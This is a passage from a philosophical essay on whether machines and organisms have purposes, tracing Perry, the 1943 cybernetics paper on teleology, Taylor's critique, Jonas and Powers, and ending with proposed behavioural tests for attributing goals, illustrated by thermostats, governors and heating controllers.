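But Perry would not have had to call the dog's early flight purposive, even though it is learned. Redintegration attaches a stimulus to whatever response happens alongside it, whether or not the response helped the animal. With this principle alone, the dog would learn to bolt early even if its owner caught it every time. The result of bolting plays no part in the learning, so the dog would fail the same test as the thermostat with the cooler. For Perry, then, learning is not enough unless the animal learns from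 the results of its actions.

Hull's later theory did include learning of that kind. He adapted Thorndike's law of effect, which says roughly that an act followed by a satisfying result becomes more likely. The kitten in the invented example learns by this rule. Perry called behaviour automatic when we can deduce the response from the stimulus by some constant or rule. But we can also deduce the chance of each of the kitten's acts by a rule, given its hunger, its box and its record of escapes. If the rule may include past results, even the kitten is automatic, and Perry's definition leaves no behaviour to contrast with automatic behaviour.

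He would do better to say that the rule may refer only to the present stimulus. The kitten then counts as purposive, because we cannot tell what it will do without knowing what has worked before. But this reading gives living things no special claim to purpose, since a machine that recorded its own successes and changed what it did when somebody moved the latch would also qualify.

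## What did cybernetics make of the distinction?

During the Second World War the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on aiming guns at aircraft. An aircraft keeps moving while the shell is in the air, so the gunner has to aim ahead of it. The two men then wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) with the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. This seven-page article, which helped to found cybernetics, sorted everything an object can do into a few kinds, based partly on whether it involves feedback and prediction.

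Warren had treated anticipation as the defining feature of purpose, and Perry had also required learning. The 1943 definition of teleology requires only error correction, not anticipation or learning. Prediction only distinguishes one kind of teleological behaviour from another.

### From a thrown stone to a torpedo

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" distinguishes two methods of study. A "functional" study examines how an object is organised inside. A "behavioristic" study treats the object as a closed box and examines its output, meaning any change it makes in its surroundings, and how that output depends on outside events. The paper adopts the behavioristic method because it can describe machines and animals in the same terms, however different their insides. It defines behaviour as any change in a thing in relation to its surroundings, a definition so broad that behaviour then has to be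 divided into classes.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first separates active from passive behaviour by the source of the energy. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy of its output. A thrown stone is passive because its energy comes from the throw. A soaring bird is also passive, because it uses energy that stays outside it in the moving air.

Whether a governor can have a purpose therefore depends on what we count as the object. A governor by itself is rather like the soaring bird, since it directs steam whose energy comes from the boiler. That would make it passive, and in the 1943 scheme only active behaviour can be purposeful. The governor, engine and boiler together are active, as are a thermostat and its furnace. The article mentions neither device, but Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow would presumably have counted the whole system as the object, as Perry did when he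 called the whole house adapted.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow called active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. They admitted that this definition was vague, and defended the idea of purpose by pointing to voluntary movement. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses the purpose, and the movements follow without her choosing which muscles to contract or in what order. They thought physiologists had failed to reproduce a voluntary act by stimulating the motor areas of the brain because the electrode set off the movement but not the purpose. This argument is odd because it relies on what happens inside a person, and they had just promised to ignore the internal workings of the things they studied.

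"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" counts only some machines as purposeful. People build roulette wheels to be purposeless. A clock has a use and runs in an orderly way, but it is not heading for any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but someone can just as easily fire it at random. The paper does call a target-seeking torpedo "intrinsically purposeful".

The governor fits the definition less well than the torpedo. It keeps correcting for as long as the engine runs, whereas the torpedo's work ends when it hits the ship, and it maintains a speed rather than reaching a position relative to another object. We can call steady running a final condition, but the definition was clearly written with pursuit in mind.

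### The snake that cannot change its mind

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls purposeful behaviour teleological only if it involves feedback, meaning control by the margin of error between the object's present state and a goal. The paper contrasts this with the feedback in an electrical amplifier, which it describes as positive, although Harold Black's telephone amplifier had used negative feedback since 1927.

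A homing torpedo has feedback because signals from the ship keep changing its course. A snake striking at a frog probably does not, because the strike is over before anything the snake sees on the way could reach its muscles and alter the movement. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" also describes a hypothetical machine set to hit a lamp, although it cannot detect light. The snake's strike and the machine's behavior both count as purposeful but not teleological.

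Yet just before giving these examples they wrote, "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back." If this is true, no behaviour without feedback is purposeful, and the snake should not be among the examples.

Nahas suggests that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses "feedback" in two ways. A signal from the goal starts any purposive act, but feedback continues to guide the act only in teleological behaviour. The paper's explanation supports this reading, since it says that signals from the goal are necessary "at some time", and the snake does see the frog before it strikes. But a signal that only starts an act is not negative feedback as the paper had just defined it, because no error controls the strike once it has begun.

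This reading also does not help with the machine that cannot detect the lamp. The person who aimed it saw the lamp, but if that is enough, a gun that somebody has aimed at a target should qualify too.

The snake might use feedback if we considered a longer stretch of its behaviour. If it misses and strikes again, the second strike depends on the result of the first, so the hunt has feedback even though each strike has none. This argument doesn't work for the machine, which gets only one attempt. The simplest fix is to drop the claim that all purposeful behaviour requires feedback. Feedback would still be enough for teleology.

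An observer can at least check the difference between the snake and the torpedo without looking inside either one. The snake misses if somebody pulls the frog aside after the strike has begun, whereas the torpedo turns when the ship does.

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* says that teleology was discredited mainly because people defined it to include a cause that comes after its effect. Its own definition avoids this, because the present error controls the behaviour. In *The Engineering of Purpose*, Cziko credits the paper with explaining purpose by circular causes acting in the present. But the paper never mentions circular causes, and says that purposefulness is "quite independent of causality". Nahas finds this claim very odd. He thinks it most likely means that causes belong to the functional study of a thing and purposes to the study of its behaviour, so the idea of a backward cause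 confuses the two.

### The cat and the mouse

An amoeba follows the source it is reacting to, but there is no evidence that it works out where a moving source is going. A cat chasing a mouse works out where the mouse is going and heads for a place it has not yet reached. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls the amoeba's behaviour non-predictive and the cat's predictive, and counts both as feedback.

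Some invented figures show what the cat gains. Suppose that a mouse is 4 metres due north of a cat and runs east at 3 metres per second, and that the cat runs at 5 metres per second. If the cat aims 3 metres ahead of the mouse, it has to run 5 metres, because

3² + 4² = 5²

and they arrive together after one second. A cat that always ran straight at the mouse would keep turning and would take 1.25 seconds. If the mouse had a hole 3.5 metres away, it would get there in about 1.17 seconds, just in time to escape the second cat but not the first.

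"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls the cat's prediction first-order because it concerns only the path of the mouse. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order, since the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone. Shooting with a sling or a bow is of a still higher order, presumably because the shooter also has to allow for the weapon. The paper suggests that rats and dogs probably cannot manage the third or fourth order, and that this might be part of the gap between people and other mammals, but it reports no experiments to show this.

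They also thought that prediction requires a sense of time and of at least one direction in space. In their view, a bloodhound following a trail does not predict, because smell gives it information only about place. This requirement fits cats and guns but is too narrow for engines, because an inertia governor predicts a wheel's speed without any information about where anything is.

The snake, the amoeba and the cat are examples from "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology". I classified the other entries in this table by applying the paper's definitions to each device together with its source of power.

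| Case | Does feedback guide it? | Does it predict? | Is it teleological? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snake striking a frog | No | Not considered | No |
| Floorboard that opens the steam valve | No | Yes | No |
| Amoeba following a source | Yes | No | Yes |
| Watt's governor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inertia governor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cat chasing a mouse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

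The floorboard does not fit the 1943 scheme. It predicts the load without any feedback from the wheel, but the scheme includes prediction only as a subdivision of feedback. Warren's best example of a purposive machine would therefore not count as teleological.

Nahas matches Perry's preparatory adjustment with predictive behaviour in the 1943 scheme, but the two are not quite the same. Although Perry's bird may use feedback to hold its course in flight, its early departure does not correct an error.

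Prediction may matter most where there is no feedback. If a fly moves at 1 metre per second and a frog's strike takes a twentieth of a second, the fly travels 5 centimetres during the strike. A frog that aimed at where the fly was when the strike began would miss, with no time to correct itself. The authors conceded that their divisions were arbitrary and that others were possible. They could have classified both the frog and the floorboard by asking about feedback and prediction separately.

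### Purpose tremor

Wiener and Bigelow had noticed that machines controlled by feedback sometimes overshoot, correct themselves too far the other way, and go on swinging more and more widely. Suppose that a hand is 10 centimetres to the left of a glass, and that in each step it moves k times the error towards the glass. If the error is e, the next error is

e × (1 − k)

A minus sign means that the hand has gone past the glass to the right.

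| Strength of correction (k) | Error at start (cm) | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 1.5 | 10 | −5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |
| 2.5 | 10 | −15 | 22.5 | −33.75 |

With the strongest correction the hand never gets there, even though every movement starts off in the right direction.

Delay can do the same damage. If a correction arrives half a swing late, the hand has already turned round, and the correction pushes it the way it is going, as a parent pushes a child on a swing. The same delay hardly matters when the error changes slowly. This is why the authors said that badly damped feedback becomes positive "for certain frequencies of oscillation". (Damping is whatever makes the swings die down.)

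Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether there was an illness in which a person who tries to pick up a pencil overshoots and begins to swing uncontrollably. According to Nahas, Rosenblueth answered at once that there was. It was called purpose tremor, and doctors often found it in people with injuries to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head. The 1943 article describes such a patient, who has no obvious trouble at rest. When he carries a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more widely as the glass gets closer, and the water spills. The article suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

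A tremor that grows as a patient's hand nears its target is better evidence for feedback in people than the similarity between a working governor and a healthy hand. A hand could be steady for many reasons, but growing swings are a specific kind of failure that engineers had already seen in machines. The resemblance does not prove that the tremor has the same cause. To test that, a physiologist would need to change the delay or strength of the patient's corrections and see whether the tremor changed as the theory predicts.

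Tremor also suggests that prediction can be useful within feedback. A forecast like the inertia governor's can reduce such swings by improving the correction, though it does not replace it.

Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) made the subject famous, but its only index entry for "purpose", as Cziko notes in *The Things We Do*, is for purpose tremor.

### A loaded wheel and a broken clock

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), Richard Taylor called the 1943 article "highly original and provocative" but attacked most of its definitions. *Philosophy of Science* published his criticisms in its October issue, followed by a reply from two of the article's three authors, Rosenblueth and Wiener, and a rejoinder from Taylor. In their reply, *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in their paper.

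Taylor pointed out that if behaviour is any change in relation to the surroundings, a motionless thing such as a milestone behaves whenever a car passes it. He also complained that the paper never defined "correlation". He took the word to mean only that two things stand in some relation, and on that reading almost anything that stops has reached a goal.

His counterexamples included a weighted roulette wheel and a clot that breaks at midnight. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" had itself used a roulette wheel and a clock as examples of purposeless machines. A wheel weighted so that it tends to stop at 17 has a definite final position. The broken clock also has a final condition, which coincides with another event. But it would be strange to say that the clock had been trying to break at midnight.

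The clock is the easier case. One breakdown at midnight could be a coincidence, so we can mend the clock and run it again. If it next breaks at twenty past four, midnight probably had nothing to do with it. Perry had already set a similar requirement, that a response vary regularly with the disturbance. The loaded wheel is harder, because it keeps stopping at or near 17 however often we spin it.

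Rosenblueth and Wiener conceded that a weighted roulette wheel could be purposeful. Nahas records that they revised their classification to allow passive behaviour to be purposeful, with the wheel and a compass as examples. They kept the word "teleological" for certain active objects, so a governor with its boiler still belonged to a narrower class than a compass did.

The revision had a price, since a compass needle already behaves a good deal like a governor. If the needle points at an angle θ away from north, the force turning it is

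−k sin θ

where k depends on the needle and on the earth's magnetic field. The minus sign means that the force opposes the error, and up to 90 degrees a larger error produces a larger force. The obvious difference is that the needle has no store of energy to release, as a boiler has. Once Rosenblueth and Wiener no longer required this for purpose, they needed some other reason not to attribute a purpose to a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl.

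Taylor also defined negative feedback in his own words, saying that an object is under such control when the effects of its behaviour act back on it "to oppose whatever it is doing". He thought this was the same idea as the 1943 definition, but he had left out the goal. On his version, Weinberger's bathtub has negative feedback. On the 1943 version, we cannot say so until somebody tells us what depth the tub is aiming at. That requirement keeps out the bathtub, but it also means that we cannot use feedback to identify the goal, because we must know the goal before we can say that there is an error.

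We could find a governor's goal by examining its arms and linkage, but Rosenblueth and Wiener ruled this out. They insisted in their reply that we should be able to recognise a purpose "from the nature of the act", without studying the thing that acts. They asked their readers to imagine a car following a man along a road to run him down. The car swerves when the man does, whether a person or a set of mechanical sense organs and controls is driving, and they asked what important difference the choice of driver would make to the analysis.

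In his rejoinder Taylor granted that they had made their position clearer, but he still doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate thing without tacitly bringing in human purposes. If the car stops half a metre short of the man, it may have failed to hit him or succeeded in frightening him. An onlooker would have to see many more chases to be sure which, but the driver would not, because, as Taylor remarked, an agent does not need to watch his own behaviour to know his purpose.

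This objection is more serious than the one about the loaded wheel. A behaviourist could perhaps answer that the driver has a quicker way of finding out the same fact, which is what he would do if the man tripped or jumped over a wall. But then the driver's purpose consists in what he is ready to do, and one chase shows only a little of that.

### Would prediction have helped?

None of these objections gives Warren an advantage over the cyberneticians. A car that predicts where the man will be might still be trying to hit him or only to frighten him. The milestone, the wheel, the clock, the car and the search for a pin that may not exist all raise the question of how to identify a goal from behaviour alone. The philosopher Hans Jonas and others later objected that the cybernetic account leaves out the agent who has the goal, and prediction doesn't supply one either.

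Taylor's positive proposal does bear on anticipation. Rosenblueth and Wiener had rebuked him for not saying what he thought purpose was, so he explained it in terms of belief and desire. He used "belief" broadly enough that a man whose chair collapses under him counts as having believed it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair.

On an account of this kind, a woman lifts a glass on purpose because she wants a drink and believes that lifting the glass will get her one. Her belief is about the result of her own act. The cat's first-order prediction is only about the mouse, and an inertia governor's forecast is only about the wheel. Neither has to include the results of running or of opening a valve. Second-order prediction comes closer to what Taylor wanted, because someone who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the stone's path, which depends on the throw.

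A short follow-up note, also titled *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* (1951), complained that the exchange had overlooked the psychological side of the problem. This seems harsh on Taylor, who had just brought in beliefs and desires. Three decades later, Falk (1981) still defended negative feedback as an account of purposiveness and argued against Taylor. He thought evolution could explain how natural feedback systems arose, but denied that evolution was itself such a system.

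C. West Churchman and Russell Ackoff offered another alternative in "Purposive Behavior and Cybernetics", also in 1950, which seems to have been based on choice. Ackoff's later book with Fred Emery, *On Purposeful Systems* (1972), starts from mechanism and, according to the summary in *Books : reviews*, derives function, choice, goal-seeking and purposefulness in that order. If a thing has to be capable of choice before it can seek a goal, the governor doesn't qualify, because at 98 revolutions per minute its valve can take only one position. The inertia governor doesn't qualify either, since a given speed and rate of slowing also leave it only one thing to do, so neither feedback nor prediction is enough for choice. Tolman's kitten meets this requirement better, because it can claw, bite or squeeze in the same box.

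### Wiener's teachers

Taylor pointed out in his rejoinder that Perry had reviewed a thesis virtually identical to the cyberneticians' more than thirty years earlier, and had used the thermostat and the steam-engine governor as examples. Perry had not been satisfied with the thesis.

Wiener may well have met these ideas as a student at Harvard, where he trained in philosophy as well as mathematics. Nahas reports that he attended courses by Perry and Holt between 1911 and 1913. Wiener wrote to Perry while at the University of Cambridge. He also took a seminar on scientific method with the philosopher Josiah Royce, and later praised it as some of the most valuable training he had ever had. Lawrence Henderson attended the same seminar.

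All this happened before Perry published his paper on tendency and adaptation in 1917, so it doesn't show that Wiener read the paper. The 1943 article cites nobody, so it doesn't show this either. Nahas calls the evidence that purposive behaviourists influenced the leading cyberneticians "limited and circumstantial", which seems right.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow could have thought of comparing an animal to a self-correcting machine without any help from Perry. Rosenblueth had worked at Harvard with the physiologist Walter Cannon, who studied homeostasis, the way a body keeps things like its temperature and blood sugar steady. Wiener and Bigelow knew about feedback from their work on guns, and thermostats were already well known.

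Wiener did not claim behaviourists as his predecessors. In a 1942 letter to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, he wrote that "no behaviorist has ever really understood the possibilities of behavior". He may or may not have had his old teachers in mind.

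## Whose purpose does a regulator serve?

The cyberneticians called a homing torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", but it is the navy that wants the ship sunk. The same distinction applies to a heating system. Suppose one has to bring an office to 20 degrees by eight in the morning and can warm it by 2 degrees an hour. If the forecast implies that the rooms will cool to 12 degrees overnight, the system starts at four, and if it implies 10 degrees, at three. The system anticipates in Perry's sense, and does so rather well. If the firm moves out and nobody switches the heating off, it will still warm the rooms on time every morning, though nobody wants them warm.

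How a system controls something depends on its sensors, forecasts and corrections, but these don't settle whose purpose the control serves. A better forecast would not give the heating system any interest in 20 degrees. A knife's purpose is extrinsic because it comes from whoever made or uses the knife. Immanuel Kant thought organisms had intrinsic purposes because, as Nahas explains, each of their parts is both a means and an end for the others. A knife's parts are not related in this way, since the handle does nothing to grow or repair the blade.

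### The engineer outside the engine

Warren thought that a self-regulating system has only the purpose somebody gives it. Hobhouse (1927) gave an argument for a similar view in *Development and Purpose*. (The book first appeared in 1913, but he largely rewrote the half containing this argument.) He asked why a certain lever in a steam engine moves. One answer is that it works the valve that lets steam into the cylinder. Another is that it is fixed to a turning axle. The second answer would still be true if somebody turned the axle by hand, or if the valve had broken off and the lever was moving to no effect.

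Hobhouse thought a full explanation needs both answers. The turning axle explains the lever's motion, but to explain how the lever came to be there we have to mention the engineer who wanted a working valve. Similarly, he said that the governor corrects the engine's speed, as a body corrects its supply of oxygen, but that its purpose lies "outside" the system because a mind devised it.

He was also too strict in thinking that an inventor can build in compensation only for deviations the inventor foresees. A governor compensates for a fall in boiler pressure even if its designer thought only about looms changing the load. The designer has to decide what the machine will correct and how, but doesn't have to foresee every cause of deviation.

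Hobhouse's better example was bone. If a broken bone heals crooked, the small plates of its spongy tissue rearrange themselves along the new lines of strain, whereas a governor with a bent arm does not rebuild its linkage. But this difference too may reflect the limits of the machines he knew. In the 1940s the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built the homeostat, a machine that changed its own electrical connections until it became stable. It could find a correction that Ashby had not chosen, although he had chosen the limits within which it had to settle.

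Perry's claim that a thermostat's human origin is accidental to how it works need not conflict with Warren and Hobhouse, because he was describing the mechanism and they were asking where its purpose comes from. Suppose that a thermostat and furnace came together by chance in an empty house. They would keep the house at 20 degrees, but this would serve nobody's purpose. If a family then moved in and liked the warmth, the thermostat would acquire a use without changing physically. An extrinsic purpose can therefore come and go while the device stays the same, so we cannot discover it by examining the device.

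### Bringing an end of one's own

Perry knew that purpose involves more than usefulness. He quoted William James, the American philosopher and psychologist, who thought that a mind serves a purpose and also "brings a final purpose—posits, declares it". Perry agreed, writing that a person does things that an onlooker judges useful and also adopts the result that makes them useful.

Perry had already rejected the idea that an orderly arrangement of parts is enough to give a thing an end. A watch is orderly, but it has an end only if something happens for the sake of that order, and we have to go to the watchmaker to find out what. He also did not think James's point required a mind separate from the body. He expected a better understanding of organisms to show them doing what James reserved for minds, and his account of learning was meant to show how. A kitten's drive to get out of a box determines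 which of its acts succeed, so the standard of success is in the kitten, not in the person watching.

Still, "posits, declares" fits a person better than a kitten. A woman can decide to learn the violin and later give it up, but the kitten presumably never decided to dislike boxes. Few animals bring a goal if that means choosing it, but if it only means having an internal standard of success, a sealed thermostat might qualify.

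McDougall made the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic teleology explicit in *The Hormic Psychology* ("hormic" comes from a Greek word for an impulse), though he was thinking of theologians, not engineers. His extrinsic teleology explains natural things by the purposes of a Creator, who either designed them once and for all or still directs them. In intrinsic teleology, a person foresees a possible event, wants it and acts to bring it about. McDougall thought that scientists had rightly stopped using the Creator's purposes as explanations, but had wrongly rejected human purposes too, as though both were supernatural. He replied that it is "as natural as falling off a log" to desire something and strive for it.

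In his account, too, the cause lies in the present rather than the future. It is the act of foreseeing an event as possible and desirable, and that act has causes of its own. He denied, however, that anyone could explain striving mechanically, and here he assumed much of what Warren had set out to question.

His distinction also allows a thing to have both kinds of purpose. A shepherd breeds and trains a sheepdog to gather sheep, so the dog serves his purpose, but it also wants to eat, and if he trained it well, it may want to gather sheep too. Showing that someone made a thing for a purpose therefore does not show that the thing has no purpose of its own. The engineer to whom Warren and Hobhouse appeal accounts for the governor's extrinsic purpose, but to deny that the governor has an intrinsic one, we need to know what the dog has that the governor lacks.

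### The pilot and the ship

Hans Jonas, a German-born philosopher who had settled in North America, proposed an answer in a 1953 critique of cybernetics and developed it in the 1960s. He accused the cyberneticians of confusing "serving a purpose" with having one and carrying it out. A torpedo, for example, only serves the purpose of the crew that fires it.

Nahas describes Jonas's example of a pilot who steers a ship with the help of instruments and motors. We readily say that the purpose is the pilot's, and nobody thinks that he and the ship have merged "into one purposive whole". If an automatic device that detects the ship's heading and moves the rudder replaced him, the cyberneticians would find the purpose in the organisation of the whole system, including its sensors and motors. But they treat the two ships alike, so they should also find the purpose in the whole system when the pilot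 is aboard. They then can't account for the ordinary fact that he wants to get somewhere and the ship does not.

They could answer that the purpose was once in the pilot and is now in the automatic device. Jonas rejected this because holding a course is only a means. The pilot steers north to reach a harbour, and he wants to reach the harbour for some further reason. A description of how his hands respond to the compass includes neither of these purposes. If he is only following orders, Jonas said, he is acting as a robot, and the purpose to explain is his commander's. If we describe the commander as another device that turns inputs into outputs, we have to look for somebody behind him. Jonas thought that the search stops only at "the ends by which we live".

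The ship example is not a serious problem for a cybernetician, who can call a system goal-directed without claiming that every part of it has the goal. The cybernetician could also treat the pilot as a smaller system that would keep trying to reach the harbour even if he had to swim. The automatic device would not, and the difference would show in their behaviour. But a cybernetician who replies this way accepts that the pilot's purpose extends well beyond steering, and still has not explained the pilot's wish to reach the harbour.

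### What a living thing has to lose

Jonas traced the pilot's ends back to a goal the pilot shares with every living thing, which is to go on existing. He wrote, "'To be' is the organism's intrinsic goal." A stone goes on existing without doing anything, but an organism stays alive only by taking in matter and energy and rebuilding itself, and it dies if it stops.

This gave Jonas a way to explain failure. The cyberneticians compared a patient with purpose tremor, who spills his water, to a machine whose corrections grow too large. Jonas objected that the patient himself has failed, because he was thirsty and wanted a drink. A governor whose swings grow similarly has failed only by the standard of the people who need a steady engine.

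One could try to build an engine with something at stake. Suppose that a steam engine pumps the water for its own boiler. If it runs too slowly, the boiler dries out and cracks, so the governor that keeps up the speed also helps to keep the engine whole. Jonas could point out that the engine would be safer still with its fire out. Unlike a hare, which dies if its metabolism stops, an engine generally lasts longest when nobody runs it.

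A candle flame is harder for him because it does exist only by burning. Perry's objection that the flame does nothing to counteract a gust of wind helps here. An organism corrects disturbances and depends on its own activity to exist, while the governor does only the first and the flame only the second.

Someone could combine them in a lamp whose weakening flame opens a valve and lets in more oil. Few people would say that the lamp wanted to stay alight. The difference is probably that the flame did not make the valve, whereas a body makes and repairs the parts that regulate it. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela put this difference at the centre of their theory of autopoiesis, or self-production, in 1972. In their account, a living system such as a cell is a network of processes that keeps regenerating itself and its boundary.

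Yet Maturana and Varela at first concluded that purpose was dispensable. They thought a cell's organisation could explain what it does, and that talk of its purposes belonged only to an observer's description. Hobhouse had noticed a similar gap between behaviour and purpose. When a runner's muscles need oxygen, he wrote, the need could act as a want and prompt an effort to relieve it. But a chemical change in the blood could also stimulate the nerves that control breathing, without any want. If the mechanism were perfect, the two cases would look the same from outside.

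Jonas filled the gap by appealing to inner experience. He argued that because we know what it is to need and want, we recognise the same inwardness in other organisms, which a disembodied observer would miss. "Life can be known only by life," he wrote. Varela came to accept this in a paper with Andreas Weber, published in 2002 after Varela's death. Nahas doubts that such an argument fits even a generous conception of science. The argument is also least convincing for simple organisms, because a person's thirst is good evidence about other people and fairly good evidence about dogs, but not much evidence about an amoeba.

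Metabolism at least gives a clear sense in which some results are good or bad *for* an organism, but it does not follow that everything the organism does is aimed at survival. A bee may die defending its hive, and the pilot may risk his life for a stranger. Jonas would do better to say that a living thing can have ends because it has needs. This would allow for ends that go beyond its needs.

### Powers and the missing dial

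The American control theorist William T. Powers gave the best reply on behalf of control systems. In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), he agreed that cybernetics had gone wrong about purpose, but blamed a misreading of control theory. A control system compares what it senses with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference. In the diagram Norbert Wiener published in 1948, the reference value came in from the left on an arrow marked "input", which psychologists took for a sensory stimulus. It was actually the system's setting, and engineers drew it as coming from outside because they built machines for people to adjust.

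Powers said that an organism has no such dial on the outside. Processes within it set its reference values, and an observer can discover those values only by seeing which states the organism keeps returning to. "Another name for a natural reference signal is purpose," he wrote. He also denied that he was treating people as machines. Automatic controllers imitated people, he argued, because engineers had designed them to take over people's jobs, such as watching a meter and adjusting a valve to hold the reading steady.

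Powers used a common laboratory task to show that the subject sets the target, which psychologists had missed. A subject moves a control to keep a spot on a screen beside a mark while something else pushes the spot around. The experimenter calls the distance between the spot and the mark the error. But the subject could just as well choose to hold the spot to one side, as a navigator may steer a few degrees off the compass course to allow for a known fault in the compass. The experimenter would then see an error that the subject did not, and could remove it only by persuading the subject to aim at the mark.

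Some simple algebra shows the two influences at work. Let i be the position of the spot in centimetres to the right of the mark, r the position the subject wants, and d the push from outside. Suppose that the subject's correction is 99 times the remaining error, r − i. Then

i = 99(r − i) + d, and therefore i = (99r + d) / 100.

| Position wanted (r) | Push from outside (d) | Where the spot settles (i) |
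|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −5 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.97 |
| 3 | −5 | 2.92 |

A push of 5 centimetres shifts the spot by half a millimetre, but when the subject changes his intended position by 3 centimetres, the spot moves almost that far. Someone who knew only about the pushes could not predict where it would settle. An experimenter can therefore estimate the subject's purpose by pushing in different directions and finding the position he defends.

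Yin (2013), a later defender of Powers, calls the thermostat "a teleological machine" in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, but says that its user sets the reference value, whereas an organism's reference values "are its own". He considers this the chief difference between organisms and the control systems people have built so far.

### What makes a setting one's own?

Powers's account partly answers Jonas's complaint that describing inputs and outputs leaves out the purpose between them, because it places a purpose there. It also explains how the pilot can steer for the sake of something else. If one control system adjusts the reference value of another, the pilot's goal of reaching the harbour can set the heading he tries to hold.

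But a setting inside the machine need not be the machine's own. A factory could fix a thermostat at 20 degrees and seal the dial in the case, and the 20 degrees would still be the manufacturer's choice. Powers required more, since he said that processes inside the organism set its reference values. Suppose we add a second controller, which checks the fuel tank and lowers the thermostat's setting to 16 degrees when the tank is less than a quarter full. A process inside the system now determines the setting, but somebody chose the quarter-tank threshold. A third controller could adjust that threshold, but somebody would have to set the third controller, so we would have the same problem as with Jonas's pilot and his commander.

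In an animal, the series probably ends with states the animal must maintain to survive, such as its temperature and blood sugar. The animal differs from the office heating because nobody chose those values. Natural selection explains why the animal has them, but it is not a user with plans for the animal.

A purpose that belongs to nobody else does not necessarily belong to the animal. A thermostat that came together by chance would have no user either. If its setting depended on how a strip of metal happened to bend, nobody would have chosen 20 degrees, and Powers would have to say either that the thermostat has a purpose of its own or that it lacks something else that an animal has. Jonas could say that it lacks a stake in the temperature, because nothing happens to it if the house goes cold.

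Knowing who or what set a reference value doesn't by itself tell us whose purpose it is. Yin allows that we can change an animal's reference values indirectly, by depriving it of something or by interfering with its nervous system. If an experimenter gives a well-fed rat a drug that makes it hungry, she has caused the hunger, but the rat is the one that wants to eat. Similarly, the subject who aims at the mark because the experimenter asked him to is still aiming at it himself.

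Powers therefore seems to turn Jonas's question into one about the standard. He explains what it is for a system to control something relative to a standard, and how an observer could discover that standard. We still need to explain why the standard should count as the system's own, and the most obvious answer is Jonas's, that the system needs the result.

### Does the comparison with machines assume an agent?

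Nahas turns Jonas's complaint into an argument against what he calls artifact models of teleology, which try to explain the purposes of living things by comparing living things with things that people make. An artifact has a purpose only because some agent made it or uses it, so anyone who explains an organism's purpose this way has to find an agent to act as its maker. But that agent's own purpose is the kind of thing that needed explaining. On this view, we should instead explain the purposes of artifacts by the purposes of the agents they help.

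Nahas's most persuasive case is the genetic program. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr argued in 1974 that an organism's development and behaviour are goal-directed because a program in its genes controls them. Mayr also said that a naval officer, not the torpedo, determines the torpedo's target. Nahas replies that a program is an artifact too, so it can no more determine its own goal than the torpedo can. A mutation might change the program so that the embryo develops without eyes. If the program defines the goal, then eyelessness is the new goal and nothing has gone wrong. To call it a mistake, we have to say that the program departs from what natural selection "wrote", but natural selection is an author only metaphorically.

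A defender of the comparison can reply that it was meant to cover only how the machine works, not its maker. Hobhouse described physiologists explaining the circulation of the blood by treating the heart as a force pump. People make pumps for their own purposes, but the explanation uses only the valves and the pressure, so it doesn't require the heart to have a maker. A thermostat may likewise show how a body holds its temperature without showing why the body has an interest in doing so. Nahas largely allows this use of machines as models of behaviour. He objects to treating the model as a complete account of purpose, and that objection seems right.

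It does not follow that control systems cannot make up an agent. A brick is a doorstop only because somebody uses it to hold a door, so we have to mention people to explain what a doorstop is, but we learn nothing from this about what people are made of. Similarly, the idea of a thermostat's purpose may depend on the idea of an agent even if agents consist of many controllers. Powers can readily make this argument, since he thought the engineers had copied the organism to begin with.

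The defender can also ask what Nahas means by an agent. If an agent is whatever has purposes of its own, the term explains hardly more than Driesch's entelechy did. Nahas admits that the account he builds on treats agency as observable and may not say clearly enough which things have it. He proposes that an agent pursues a way of life, in which many goal-directed activities fit together over its whole life. A hare feeds, hides, runs from foxes and raises young, and it stops feeding when a fox appears. The office heating has one job, and it would keep heating a burning building if the thermometer stayed cold. An observer can check this difference, but the argument about artifacts does not settle whether a large enough collection of controllers could fit its activities together as the hare does. That depends on how the controllers are connected.

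## What does the distinction imply for attributing goals to machines?

Nobody has a reliable test for whether a machine's ends are its own. It is easier to find out how a machine pursues an end, whoever the end belongs to, and the distinctions that Warren, Perry and the cyberneticians argued over suggest three experiments:

1. The disturbance test: disturb the system. Does it correct the disturbance?
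2. The warning test: give it a sign of a coming disturbance. Does it prepare?
3. The rewiring test: change what its actions bring about, and let it learn. Does it change its actions?

They are easiest to compare on machines that do the same job. Suppose four different controllers each run the office heating from the earlier example, which warms the office by 2 degrees an hour and has to bring it to 20 degrees by eight.

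### Four controllers for one office

A thermostat passes the disturbance test because the heater runs longer if somebody opens a window. This supports the modest claim that the system regulates the room's temperature and will probably offset disturbances nobody has tried, such as a cracked pane. The test keeps us from calling something a regulator merely because it usually returns to the same state, as a candle flame does. But a bathtub with a running tap also passes, so passing is weak evidence of anything we would want to call a goal.

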